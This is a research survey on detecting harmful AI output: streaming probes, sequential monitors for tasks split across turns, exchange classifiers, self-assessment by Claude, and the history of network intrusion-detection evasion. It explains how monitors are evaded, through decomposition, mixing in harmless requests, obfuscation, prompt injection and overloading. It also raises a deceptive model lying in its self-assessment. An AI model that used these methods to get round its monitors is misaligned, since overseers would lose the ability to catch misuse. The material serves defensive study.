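Averaging the two models also reduced detection of harm that begins partway through a response. In an earlier round of training, the averaged model scored 81.0% on the benchmarks and had a recall of 47.6% on such harm. The corrected model alone scored 76.3% on the benchmarks but had a recall of 72.6%. A developer who chose between them by benchmark score would pick the one that misses more late harm. Lenin and colleagues suggest giving the corrected model more weight where early detection matters more than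 the overall score. They publish no matched-pair result for the released guard, so it is unclear how much of the original shortcut remains.

Averages can also hide failures on very short answers. Some decision rules flag a response only after a long run of high scores, so they can never flag a harmful answer of a few tokens. Such answers are rare in most test sets, so the rules still score well. The English version of the guard therefore stops a response after one very high score or two fairly high scores in a row.

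### A streaming probe trained on whole-exchange labels

Marking where harm begins takes a lot of work. Cunningham and colleagues trained an activation probe for streaming without those marks. Each training example is a prompt and its response, with a single label for the whole exchange.

Such labels cause a problem for a probe that has to give a verdict at every token. Suppose two responses share the same harmless opening, and one of them later turns harmful. If the probe learns equally from every position, the opening counts as harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The probe ends up giving the opening a 50% probability of harm, although it is harmless.

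Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. The first is smoothing. During training, the probe's score at each position is an average over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16,

where zₜ is the raw score at token t. As in the short-window probe for Gemini, one stray high score then has little effect. In use, the probe replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. This needs only one stored number per response instead of the last 16 scores.

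The second change is a weighted loss, in which positions with high scores count more:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(z̄ᵢ/τ), L = Σₜ wₜ × ℓₜ.

Here ℓₜ is the ordinary prediction error at position t, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

For example, the probe might give smoothed scores of −4, −4 and +3 to the three positions in a harmful exchange. The first two positions are a harmless opening, so their low scores are correct. With equal weights, the loss is 2.70, nearly all of it from the opening, so training would push those correct scores up. With the weighted loss, the third position has 99.8% of the weight and the loss is 0.06.

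If the whole exchange is harmless and the probe gives the same three scores, the +3 is a false alarm. It again gets almost all the weight, so the loss is 3.04, compared with 1.03 under equal weights. The heavier penalty suits streaming, where a single alarm blocks the rest of the response.

Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every monitor to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations and compared how many attacks succeeded. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones.

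The new loss also did better than two alternatives based on the highest score so far. In one, only the highest-scoring position affects training, which can make learning difficult. A probe that read internal states from all layers of the monitored model let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The full probe nearly matched a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

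This test does not show how early the probe detects harm, because Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the probe raised an alarm at any point, even after harmful text had come out. They note that this may understate the attacks' success. The training labels do not mark where harm begins, and the weighted loss rewards a high score anywhere in a harmful exchange, so the probe could in principle learn to react to the prompt, as the first version of Lenin and colleagues' guard did. A matched-pair test would show whether the probe does this.

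## Harm spread over several turns

A monitor that reads every response to its end can still miss harm when each response is only one piece of a larger task. Decomposition splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Pramod and colleagues formally define it as turning a harmful goal into a sequence of requests that together achieve it, although no single request does. The harmful tasks in their benchmark take 3 to 13 requests, with a median of 7.

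### Why separate verdicts cannot settle the whole

Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 pursues a harmful project with four parts. Each part also turns up in 1% of harmless conversations, independently of the others. After a monitor has seen j of the parts, the probability that the conversation is harmful is about

10⁻⁵ / (10⁻⁵ + 0.01ʲ),

which is 0.1% after one part, 9% after two, 91% after three and 99.9% after four. A monitor that judges each part alone never gets beyond 0.1%. If its threshold were low enough to flag the parts anyway, it would also flag about 4% of harmless conversations.

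The monitor could instead score each part separately and add up the scores. That works in this example because every part is 100 times as common in the harmful project as elsewhere. Adding scores fails when only the combination of parts is harmful. Suppose there are four parts, a, b, c and d, where a with b and c with d are harmful, but a with c and b with d are harmless. If the monitor flags any pair that scores at least θ, the four scores must total at least 2θ for it to flag both harmful pairs, but less than 2θ for it to pass both harmless ones. No set of separate scores can do both, so the monitor has to read the parts together.

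Even then, the monitor may be unable to tell what the user intends. A security tester or a chemist may have good reasons to ask about all four parts, and in such fields a user who asks about one part is more likely to ask about the others, even in harmless conversations.

How much a monitor must read depends on how far apart the parts of a harmful output are. If they are all in one response, a monitor that reads the whole response processes them together, though one that scores short windows separately may not. If they are spread over a conversation, the monitor also needs the earlier turns. If they are spread over several sessions or accounts, the provider has to link the records before a monitor can compare the parts.

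Pramod and colleagues describe another case in which one AI agent passes each request to a different agent. None of the receiving agents has the whole task, but the agent that hands out the work does, so its transcript is the natural one to monitor. A company can monitor that transcript only if it runs the agent that produces it.

### Monitors that reread the conversation

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy for harm spread over a single conversation. Its sequential monitor is a prompted language model that rereads all the requests so far whenever a new one arrives and judges them together. The paper's scoring credits a monitor for any flag at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable, so a monitor that flags the first request scores as well as one that flags only after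 evidence appears.

Pramod and colleagues wanted to know whether monitors flag the right moment. They turned the request lists of Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues into full transcripts, with Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, writing the agent's replies and simulating the results of its tools. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts:

- 582 harmful decompositions and 583 harmless tasks of the same shape;
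- 582 harmful decompositions with harmless requests mixed in;
- 1,644 controls in which the agent follows a harmful transcript up to some point and then refuses;
- 2,828 transcripts about prompt injection, in which a harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool result, such as an email.

Each harmful transcript has a marked harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to an act that is harmful in itself and closes at the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message transcript about data theft, the window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a first flag at message 14 is early and one at message 71 is late. The median window for decomposition is ten messages.

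They tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows five of them, all running on Gemma 4. AUC is the probability that a harmful transcript gets a higher top score than a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recall is the share of harmful transcripts flagged when at most 10% of harmless ones are flagged. The last two columns give the share of harmful transcripts whose first flag fell inside the window. The second-to-last column uses the most favourable threshold, and the last uses a threshold fixed in advance on separate harmless transcripts.

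| Monitor | AUC | Recall | In window, best threshold | In window, threshold fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, rates the agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Whole conversation, rates the tasks' intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| Whole conversation, rates the agent's action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
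| Simplest prompt of Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% | 2.6% |

Reading the whole conversation raised recall by about 15 to 17 points over reading one message at a time. The sequential monitor also had a higher AUC than the single-message monitor on all nine models that ran both, so the result is not limited to Gemma. Even a model with 2 billion parameters reached a recall of 88%.

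Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard received the whole conversation, as the sequential monitor did, but caught only 83% and 69% of the decompositions without added requests. The sequential monitor caught 97.5%, and the single-message monitor caught 81%. More text alone therefore does not explain the sequential monitor's gain. The instruction to consider the tasks together probably accounts for much of the difference, though the underlying models differ too.

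Monitors that rate the agent's action have an advantage outside decomposition. On prompt injection, the monitor that rated the agent's action reached an AUC of 0.985, while the one that rated the tasks' intent fell to 0.52. Every injection transcript contains the harmful instruction, even when the agent ignores it, so a monitor that reacts to the content can't detect whether the agent obeyed.

### What the window scores measure

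Each monitor in the table placed its first flag inside the window in at most half of the harmful decompositions. Nearly all the misplaced flags came before the window. With the threshold fixed in advance, the monitor that rated the tasks' intent flagged 89% of harmful transcripts before the window opened and 1% after it closed.

An early flag still stops the harm if the system ends the conversation there, so a low window score does not mean the harm gets through. Recall is the more useful figure for an operator who only wants to block harmful tasks. The window score matters more to an operator who must justify each block with evidence, or who wants agents to finish legitimate work that resembles the start of a crime.

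Some sensible flags also count as early because of how the window is defined. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags and found 18 on preparatory steps, such as drafting a deceptive document, which their rules place before the window. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one had no basis in the conversation. Opening the window four messages sooner raised the best score in the table from 49.5% to 63.3%. The boundary is uncertain because a language model placed it. A second model, given 40 of the same transcripts, chose the same message in 27.

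The weakest results are partly due to when the monitor gives its verdicts. The monitor that rates the tasks' intent gives a verdict after user messages too, and it often flags the request just before the agent acts on it, which is one message too early for credit. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the verdicts on the agent's messages, its best window score rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

A monitor that reads one message at a time had 78% recall, but it should catch almost nothing if every part really looks harmless. In most of these transcripts, the agent eventually does something harmful in itself, so a single message reveals the task. The labelling model found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 transcripts, and these are the closest to the strict definition. They have no window, and both the recall figures and the window scores exclude them.

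### Harmless requests mixed in

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues found that placing unrelated harmless requests between the harmful ones makes decomposition harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues repeated the test by inserting a harmless request into each gap with a probability of one half. Recall fell for every monitor, but by only one to five percentage points on Gemma and two to five on Qwen3.6. AUC on Gemma changed by at most 0.012. The window scores changed by −5 to +3 points on Gemma and −9 to +2 on Qwen3.6.

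The test added little harmless text. A task with seven requests has six gaps and receives three harmless requests on average, so about 70% of the requests still belong to the harmful task. In the LongGuard tests of dilution, the harmful share fell below 0.5%. The altered transcripts also averaged 42 messages, compared with 28 for the harmless controls, which gave a monitor more opportunities to flag them and may have hidden some of the loss. The result suggests that sequential monitors tolerate a few distractions, but it does not show how they would do on seven harmful-task requests scattered among several hundred harmless ones.

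### Refused tasks and the false-alarm budget

Monitors also flagged many of the refusal controls, in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors that rated the agent's action flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most models, and monitors that rated the tasks' intent flagged 82% to 99% on the nine models where they could meet the 10% limit. The intent monitors rated the refusal message itself 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 for suspicion on most models. An agent that explains why it is declining a fraud gives such a monitor further evidence that the user was attempting one. In the earlier tests, refusal wording pushed the guard models towards a "safe" verdict, so the same cue can mislead monitors in opposite directions.

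Whether these flags are errors depends on the monitor's purpose. The user asked for something harmful, and a team that looks for malicious accounts may want to know. But nothing harmful reached the user, and each flag takes up time that reviewers could have spent on a task the agent carried out.

Live services also need a false positive limit far below 10%. At 2%, five of the six combinations of main monitor and threat on Gemma had no usable threshold because of the rating scale. If more than 2% of harmless transcripts receive the top score of 10, even the highest threshold exceeds the limit. The scale also caused problems for Claude Haiku 4.5 at the 10% limit, because it gave whole-number ratings. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts and a threshold of 10 flagged none, so Pramod and colleagues had to use 10, and recall was only 55%. Its AUC was about 0.95, so the model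 ranked the transcripts well and lost recall mainly because its scores were too coarse.

### Adding up suspicion turn by turn

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) report a much less favourable result in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of six jailbreak defences. They tested the defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using attacks that were already public. One defence, a sequential monitor, failed to flag 87.9% of the conversations where the jailbreak succeeded.

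The framework they audited leaves open how a monitor should combine evidence from successive turns, so Pratap and colleagues supplied a rule of their own. It is CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. Each turn i gets a score ℓᵢ, positive if the turn looks more like an attack than like ordinary use, and the monitor keeps a running total:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ).

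The monitor stops the conversation when the running total of turn scores reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, three consecutive turns that score +1 are enough to stop it. If every turn scores −0.5, the total stays at zero however long the conversation lasts.

CUSUM detects a change about as fast as any rule can, but only if scores average below zero in harmless conversations and above zero once an attack begins. Decomposition removes that difference by making each turn look ordinary. The audit therefore illustrates the limit of adding up separate scores, and it is weaker evidence about a monitor that reads all the turns as one text.

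The 12.1% of attacks caught here does not contradict the recall of about 95% in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, because the two measurements differ in several other ways. The audited monitor judges the user's prompts and does not see the harmful answers. The 12.1% also covers only attacks that had already overcome the model's own training, which are likely to be the harder ones. However, the attackers did not know which defence they faced, so an attacker who did could probably evade this monitor at least as often.

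Keeping a running total of suspicion can work when the individual pieces are slightly suspicious. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) in which an AI agent spread a covert task over several contributions to a software project. Monitors that were just given more history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

### Judging the response together with the prompt

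An exchange classifier handles harm whose parts lie close together, in a prompt and the response to it. Cunningham and colleagues developed theirs after testers found two classes of attack on the older pair of separate classifiers: output obfuscation attacks, which disguise the response, and reconstruction attacks, which scatter a harmful request across a larger, harmless context. The exchange classifier can often recognise a scattered request once the model begins to answer it.

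Red-teamers, people paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions that were each at least half as complete as an unprotected model's. The table includes a later two-stage version, described below. The compute figures are relative to the older pair, and the last one was calculated from the published ratios.

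| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | About 1.5 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | About 0.3 |

At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities instead of two. If the two systems were equally easy to break, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the exchange classifier's favour about a quarter of the time. The two-stage version adds some support. Together, the systems with exchange classifiers had seven vulnerabilities in 795,000 queries, and chance alone would produce an advantage that large about 8% of the time. This combined figure is rough because Cunningham and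 colleagues changed the questions and the payments to red-teamers before the last test, and because queries from one red-teamer are not independent.

The time attackers needed is further evidence, though it also comes from few cases. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model, after an average of 27 hours of reported work. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours.

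The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues think this hardly affects the comparison, since earlier work had found that a system's resistance to attack depends mainly on its classifiers. A more capable model might still give fuller answers under a disguise, or refuse more often on its own, and the test can't separate these effects from the classifier's.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair because it read responses with a larger model. The two-stage version sends everything through a small exchange classifier and passes only about 10% of traffic to a larger one. It uses 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, partly because its second classifier is newer and better optimised, which alone cut compute by a factor of three. The final system, which adds activation probes, uses more than 40 times less compute than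 the single exchange classifier.

Red-teamers took an average of 33 hours to find a high-risk vulnerability in the two-stage version. None of their attacks got answers to all eight questions that were nearly as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, experts outside the paid programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find attacks that worked on most questions.

These tests measure attacks on the whole system and don't separately score tasks that users split over many turns. The results support reading the prompt and response together, but they are only indirect evidence about tasks split this way. An exchange classifier that is given only one conversation also has no access to parts of a task in another.

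### Letting the model assess its own conversation

In October 2026 Anthropic described a monitor that judges whole conversations at little extra cost (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). Claude assesses the conversation right after each of its responses. It states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

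The method takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. The model only has to read a short instruction and write a few tokens. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at less than 2%.

On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Both figures measure agreement with another language model, not the share of all harmful conversations that the method finds. If both models overlook a harmful task split skilfully across turns, neither figure reflects the miss. Self-assessment may also catch harm that the classifier overlooks, in which case the correct flag is counted as a false positive.

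A false-positive rate of 1% is also too high for automatic blocking. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the 78% detection rate applies to all harmful conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 harmful conversations in a million and about 10,000 harmless ones. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic runs the method in the background and does not use it to block responses. As a live filter, it would have reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which attempts were blocked and try again. Every night, the background system groups the day's flags by organisation and refers accounts with several serious flags to the safety team.

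Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This is good evidence that it is a useful addition to Anthropic's other monitors, although the agreement figures don't measure its overall recall.

The main objection to self-assessment is that it lacks independence. In the blog post *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O’Shei (2026) points out that an attack that persuaded the model to cooperate may still influence it when it assesses the conversation. A separate monitor may understand less, but the attacker's framing has not already influenced it. O’Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and separate monitors.

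A model may recognise that a request is harmful and still help with it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that models often answered requests that they correctly identified as harmful, up to 30% for Claude 3.7 and more than 50% for Mistral Large. In such cases, a second question asking the model whether the request is harmful could flag the help it gave in its first answer. But these are old models, and recognising a plainly harmful request is easier than seeing the purpose behind seven ordinary ones.

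凤凰网 reports that Claude learned self-assessment from examples labelled by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it may share that model's gaps. According to the report, a model that had learned to deceive its users could also lie in its self-assessment. That would be a serious problem for monitoring the model's own intentions, but it matters less when the model is honest and the user is hiding something.

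### The price of a longer memory

Showing a monitor more turns or sessions lets it compare more parts, but it also adds harmless text that may dilute the harmful content. The decomposition transcripts in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark averaged 28 to 42 messages, which is too short to test how well sequential monitors work over long use. Some of the agent monitors in *The Oversight Gap* worked well only on short sessions.

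Extract-and-evaluate, the monitor with the best window scores in the table above, partly addresses this problem. One call to a language model picks out suspicious quotations from the conversation, and a second call judges only those quotations and the original task, which keeps the text for the final verdict short. But the method depends on the first call choosing the right passages, and that call may miss a passage that looks entirely harmless. With thresholds fixed in advance, recall was 92% with Gemma as the underlying model and 54% with Qwen3.6, where the threshold turned out much stricter than intended.

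Rereading is expensive because the early messages pass through the monitor again and again. If a conversation has N messages of equal length and the monitor rereads everything after each one, it processes

N(N + 1)/2

messages instead of N. For 30 messages that is 465, or 15.5 times as much, and for 300 messages it is about 150 times as much. A system can avoid most of this by keeping intermediate results in memory, as self-assessment does, or by giving verdicts less often, which leaves more text unchecked between them. Letting the monitor reason at length is a poor use of the money saved. For the prompts of Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, Pramod and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning multiplied the monitor's output by 49 to 80 on Gemma and raised AUC by at most 0.036. On Qwen3.6 it lowered AUC.

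False alarms accumulate over sessions much as they do over the windows of a long text. If an account holds 100 harmless conversations in a day and a monitor has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Requiring three flags lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 8%, which is still too many accounts for a large provider to review by hand. In practice, errors will cluster on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as security researchers, and a rule that counts flags will select the same people repeatedly. It helps to consider how serious the flags are and to keep a record of authorised work.

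Counting flags fails when a harmful task is split into sessions that each look harmless, because the monitor raises no flags for the nightly grouping to count. To find such a task, the provider has to compare what the sessions contain, which requires keeping the conversations or at least a summary of each. Summaries take less space and reveal less about the user, but they may omit the detail that connects one session with the next.

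Some business customers do not let Anthropic keep their conversations. In November 2026 the company opened a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for these customers. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, the product looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversation data stays in the customer's own cloud. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, also describes it as a way to detect misuse while keeping zero retention. This allows a longer memory without a central store of conversations. It does not connect the activity of someone who divides a task among unrelated accounts or different AI companies, because no single memory contains all the parts.

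## How network intrusion detection dealt with similar gaps

A network intrusion detection system, or detector, is a program that reads the traffic entering an organisation's network and raises an alarm when it recognises an attack. Like an output monitor, it reads data on its way to a recipient, and it fails when harmful data gets through unrecognised. Researchers have published methods of evading detectors, and defences against those methods, since 1998.

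### Packets and signatures

Computers send data over the internet in packets, small blocks that each carry some of the data and a header with delivery information. The Internet Protocol (IP), used in two versions, IPv4 and IPv6, moves packets from one machine to another. If a packet is too large for a link on its route, IP can split it into fragments. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) works on top of IP and numbers the pieces of a longer message so that the recipient can put them in order. Pieces can arrive out of order, arrive twice or get lost.

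Many detectors use signature matching, which means searching the data for strings known from earlier attacks. Suppose a detector has to find the forbidden word "umbrella", which arrives in two packets, "umbr" and "ella". The detector will miss the word if it searches each packet separately, so it has to join the packets first.

Reassembly means putting a message's packets back in order before inspecting it. This takes little memory when the packets arrive in order. To find an eight-letter word, the detector only has to carry over the last seven letters from one packet to the next. But if a packet is missing, the detector must store everything it receives after the gap until that packet arrives.

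### What a passive detector cannot know

Early commercial detectors were passive, meaning they read copies of packets and did not sit in the packets' path. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998), Ptacek and Newsham identified two basic problems with this design.

One problem for network intrusion detection is that packets do not contain enough information to predict what the recipient will do with them. The detector is a separate machine, often at a different point in the network, so a packet it reads may never reach the recipient. The recipient may also discard a packet because it has run out of memory, or because its operating system handles unusual packets differently from the detector.

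Attackers can exploit such differences through insertion or evasion. In insertion, the detector accepts data that the recipient rejects, so an added "x" could make the detector read "umbrxella" while the recipient reads "umbrella". In evasion, the detector rejects data that the recipient accepts, so it could lose a letter and read "umbrlla". Making the detector stricter reduces insertion but helps evasion, because the detector then rejects more packets that a lenient recipient would accept.

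The other problem is that a passive detector always fails open when it crashes or falls behind. Attackers can cause this deliberately by exhausting the detector's processor, memory, disk space or network connection. The detector is easier to overload than any one of the machines it protects because it has to follow all their connections.

Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products: RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and Network Flight Recorder (NFR). They sent a well-known web attack to a test machine in 27 ways and compared each product's alarms with what the machine received. All four recognised the attack when it arrived in a single packet and when it arrived one character at a time, in order. None recognised it when IP had split the packets into fragments, even if every fragment arrived in order.

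NFR reassembled a fragmented packet correctly in a separate test, but it did not use that function when searching TCP messages for signatures, so it missed signatures in messages that arrived in fragments. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that a skilled attacker could completely evade every product they examined, and that the vendors had not tested their products adequately.

Their results do not rank the products, because one bug could make a product fail several tests. They also had only limited access to NetRanger, which another organisation ran for them, and could not perform seven of the tests on it.

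In *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001), Handley, Paxson and Kreibich separated three causes of such failures. A detector may not analyse a protocol fully, for example because it ignores fragments. It may not know how the recipient's software treats ambiguous packets, or which packets will reach the recipient. Better programming can solve only the first problem. To solve the other two, the detector needs information that the packets do not contain, or the ambiguity has to be removed.

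### Reassembly with limited memory

Reassembly gives attackers a new target because the detector has to store unfinished messages. An attacker can exhaust the detector's memory by sending the beginnings of many packets and never completing them.

Handley and colleagues limit the memory for fragments and discard the oldest ones when it is full. This rarely affects ordinary traffic because the fragments of one packet usually arrive close together. For the same reason, an attacker has to send fragments at a very high rate to push out those of other users. IP does not guarantee delivery, so software that uses it can already cope with an occasional loss.

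The effect of this limit depends on where the program runs. Handley and colleagues designed the program for a device that traffic passes through. If that device discards a fragment, the recipient never gets it, so the system fails closed. A passive detector that discards the same fragment fails open, because the recipient still receives it and may complete the packet.

Limiting memory use is harder for TCP, because a connection can stay open indefinitely without carrying any data, and a detector cannot keep a record of every silent connection forever. Ptacek and Newsham point out that if the detector deletes a record after a pause and the connection then continues, the detector has lost the start of the message. It could instead keep the record until it sees the packets that close the connection, but attackers can fake some of these.

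Operators can also limit how far into a message the detector reads. Snort and Suricata, two widely used open-source detectors, have settings for this inspection depth, the network counterpart of truncation. The limit reduces processing and caps the memory that one connection can use. A detector that stores up to 1 megabyte for each of 100,000 open connections can need about 100 gigabytes of memory.

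A depth limit makes sense if most attacks can be detected early in a connection, but the detector never reads anything past the limit. Similarly, a monitor given a truncated answer never reads the part that was cut off.

### Rewriting ambiguous traffic

Even a detector that reassembles every piece can reconstruct a different message from the one the recipient gets if two pieces contain different data for the same position. Suppose one piece supplies an "e" as the fifth letter of "umbrella" and an overlapping piece supplies an "o". Some operating systems keep the older data and others the newer, so one recipient gets "umbrella" and another gets "umbrolla".

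Normalisation means rewriting ambiguous data so that the monitor and the recipient must interpret it the same way. Handley and colleagues built a normaliser called norm, which sits between the internet and an organisation's network. The detector reads the traffic after norm has processed it. When norm receives two versions of the same data, it can replace the later version with the earlier one before forwarding it. The detector and the recipient then both get the earlier version, whichever one each would otherwise have used.

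Handley and colleagues looked for possible ambiguities by going through the packet headers field by field. For each field they asked what values it could take, how an attacker might exploit them, and how a correction would affect legitimate traffic. They identified 73 normalisations for four protocols and implemented 54. Some of these correct oddities for which they knew of no attack, because they thought they had probably missed some attacks.

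#### Damage to legitimate traffic

Some corrections break useful functions. Each IP packet carries a counter that limits how many devices may forward it. A packet with a low counter may pass the detector and expire before it reaches the recipient, so the normaliser norm raises the counter. This stops traceroute, a tool engineers use to find the path their packets take, from working through the normaliser, because traceroute depends on low counters. It also means that packets caught in a loop through the normaliser may circulate forever.

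Handley and colleagues therefore made most normalisations optional. An organisation has to decide which functions its users need and how much protection it is willing to give up for them.

A normaliser that has just restarted also has no record of connections that were already open. Blocking them interrupts legitimate work, but accepting every packet that appears to belong to an old connection lets an attacker fill the normaliser's memory with false ones. Norm instead removes the data from an unknown incoming packet and forwards the rest as a probe. If the connection exists, the recipient's reply confirms it, and norm starts a record. TCP later resends the removed data.

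The probe cannot recover how two machines interpret the field that controls how much data may be in transit. They agree on this through an option sent only at the start of a connection, and Handley and colleagues found no fully reliable way to infer it after a restart. A normaliser can avoid the problem by removing the option from every new connection, but this slows down fast connections over long distances.

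#### Speed

Handley and colleagues tested norm on a PC that cost less than $1,000. They used 100,000 packets from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's internet link, along with altered versions of them. For the fragment tests, they cut the packets into about 3 million small fragments and shuffled them.

| Traffic | Packets or fragments per second | Data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original packets, copied without any checks | 727,270 packets | 2,856 Mb/s |
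| Original packets, all checks | 101,000 packets | 397 Mb/s |
| Every TCP packet sent twice, all checks | 60,220 packets | 236 Mb/s |
| Small fragments, lightly shuffled | 299,670 fragments | 86 Mb/s |
| Small fragments, heavily shuffled | 144,870 fragments | 41 Mb/s |

Norm processed ordinary traffic at about twice the combined two-way capacity of a 100-megabit-per-second link. Heavily shuffled fragments arrived on such a link faster than norm could process them, so it would have to drop some of them under a severe attack.

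These figures leave out the time taken to move packets between the network and the program. That time is long for an ordinary program like Norm, but Handley and colleagues expected a version built into the operating system to avoid most of it. Networks and processors have become much faster since 2001, so the table is more useful for comparing how long the tasks take than for estimating what a normaliser can handle today.

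Norm made 112,308 changes to the 100,000 original packets, nearly all simple ones to IP headers. It therefore altered much harmless traffic to remove ambiguities that only a few attackers would use.

#### An ambiguity that norm cannot remove

Some ambiguities depend on the program that receives the data. TCP lets a sender mark one character as urgent. Depending on a setting in the receiving program, that character either stays in the text or arrives separately, so the same packets can produce "robot" or "root". Both readings are legitimate, and a normaliser without access to the setting cannot determine which one the program will use.

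Handley and colleagues think this case matters little in practice, because the programs they know of use one setting for a whole connection. A detector can follow both readings until it is clear which is right. The case still shows that a normaliser needs information about the recipient whenever the standards leave a choice to the application.

### Matching the recipient's interpretation

A detector can also leave the traffic unchanged and interpret it as the recipient would. In 2003 Shankar and Paxson proposed active mapping, in which the operator probes each machine in advance and builds a profile of its position in the network and how it handles ambiguous packets. The detector looks up the recipient's profile whenever it meets an ambiguity. This adds little processing while traffic is flowing and does not break tools such as traceroute, but the operator has to update the profiles as machines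 and routes change.

Snort and Suricata use a related method, target-based reassembly. Each has several reassembly policies, each modelled on a family of operating systems, and the operator assigns a policy to each address on the network. For example, if a recipient keeps the older data when pieces overlap, the detector does too. The policies are based on operating system tests that Novak and Sturges published in 2005 and 2007. Zeek, another widely used detector, applies a single policy to every recipient and can raise an alert when pieces overlap.

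Assigning policies takes a lot of work, as Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overlapping data in network protocols*. An organisation may have hundreds of machines or more, their addresses may change, and several operating systems may share one address. The detector's developers also have to test new versions of each operating system and update the policies. Software that identifies operating systems from their traffic could automate the assignment but not the testing.

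If the detector does not know which interpretation is right, it can follow several at once. Handley and colleagues call this bifurcating analysis. It works well for a single choice that holds for a whole connection, as in the "robot" example. If an attacker can add a new choice with each packet, the number of interpretations doubles every time. Twenty independent two-way choices give

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

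interpretations, which no detector could follow for every connection.

The most direct way to learn what the recipient reads is to run the detector on the recipient's machine, after the operating system has reassembled the data. This removes the ambiguity in IP and TCP. But the organisation must then install and maintain a detector on every machine, while a network detector can protect a whole site from a few points.

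### Blocking in the path

An inline detector sits in the path of traffic, so it can inspect each packet before forwarding it and drop the harmful ones. Unlike a passive detector, it can fail closed. It also delays traffic, and the network's availability depends on it.

The design of Norm, which is not itself a detector, shows what failing closed involves. When memory runs short, Norm can end connections that are making no progress and keep the rest. When it appears to be under attack, it creates new TCP records only if a machine inside the network takes part in the connection. Some legitimate users then get slower service or lose their connections. An attacker who overloads the processor can slow traffic but cannot get an ambiguous packet through.

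Automatic blocking also makes false alarms more harmful. Some of the products that Ptacek and Newsham tested could respond to an attack by telling a router to block the sender's address. Since senders can forge addresses, an attacker could fake an attack from an essential service, such as the servers that translate website names into addresses, and the detector would cut that service off. Ptacek and Newsham advised operators not to react automatically to attacks that are easy to forge.

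An inline detector that drops only the offending packet avoids some of this danger, because it does not have to block everything from the same address. It still has to interpret the packet correctly before deciding whether to drop it. Although it can control the traffic passing through it, it cannot reliably predict how the recipient will resolve an ambiguity unless it also normalises what it forwards.

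Neither Ptacek and Newsham nor Handley and colleagues measured what share of attacks inline blocking stops. Their work supports inline blocking as a way to avoid failing open, but provides little evidence about how much it improves detection.

### Protocol rules that forbid ambiguity

The standards for IPv4 and TCP allow overlapping pieces and do not specify which data the recipient should keep. Operating systems can therefore handle overlaps differently and still comply, so a detector has to account for each system's behavior.

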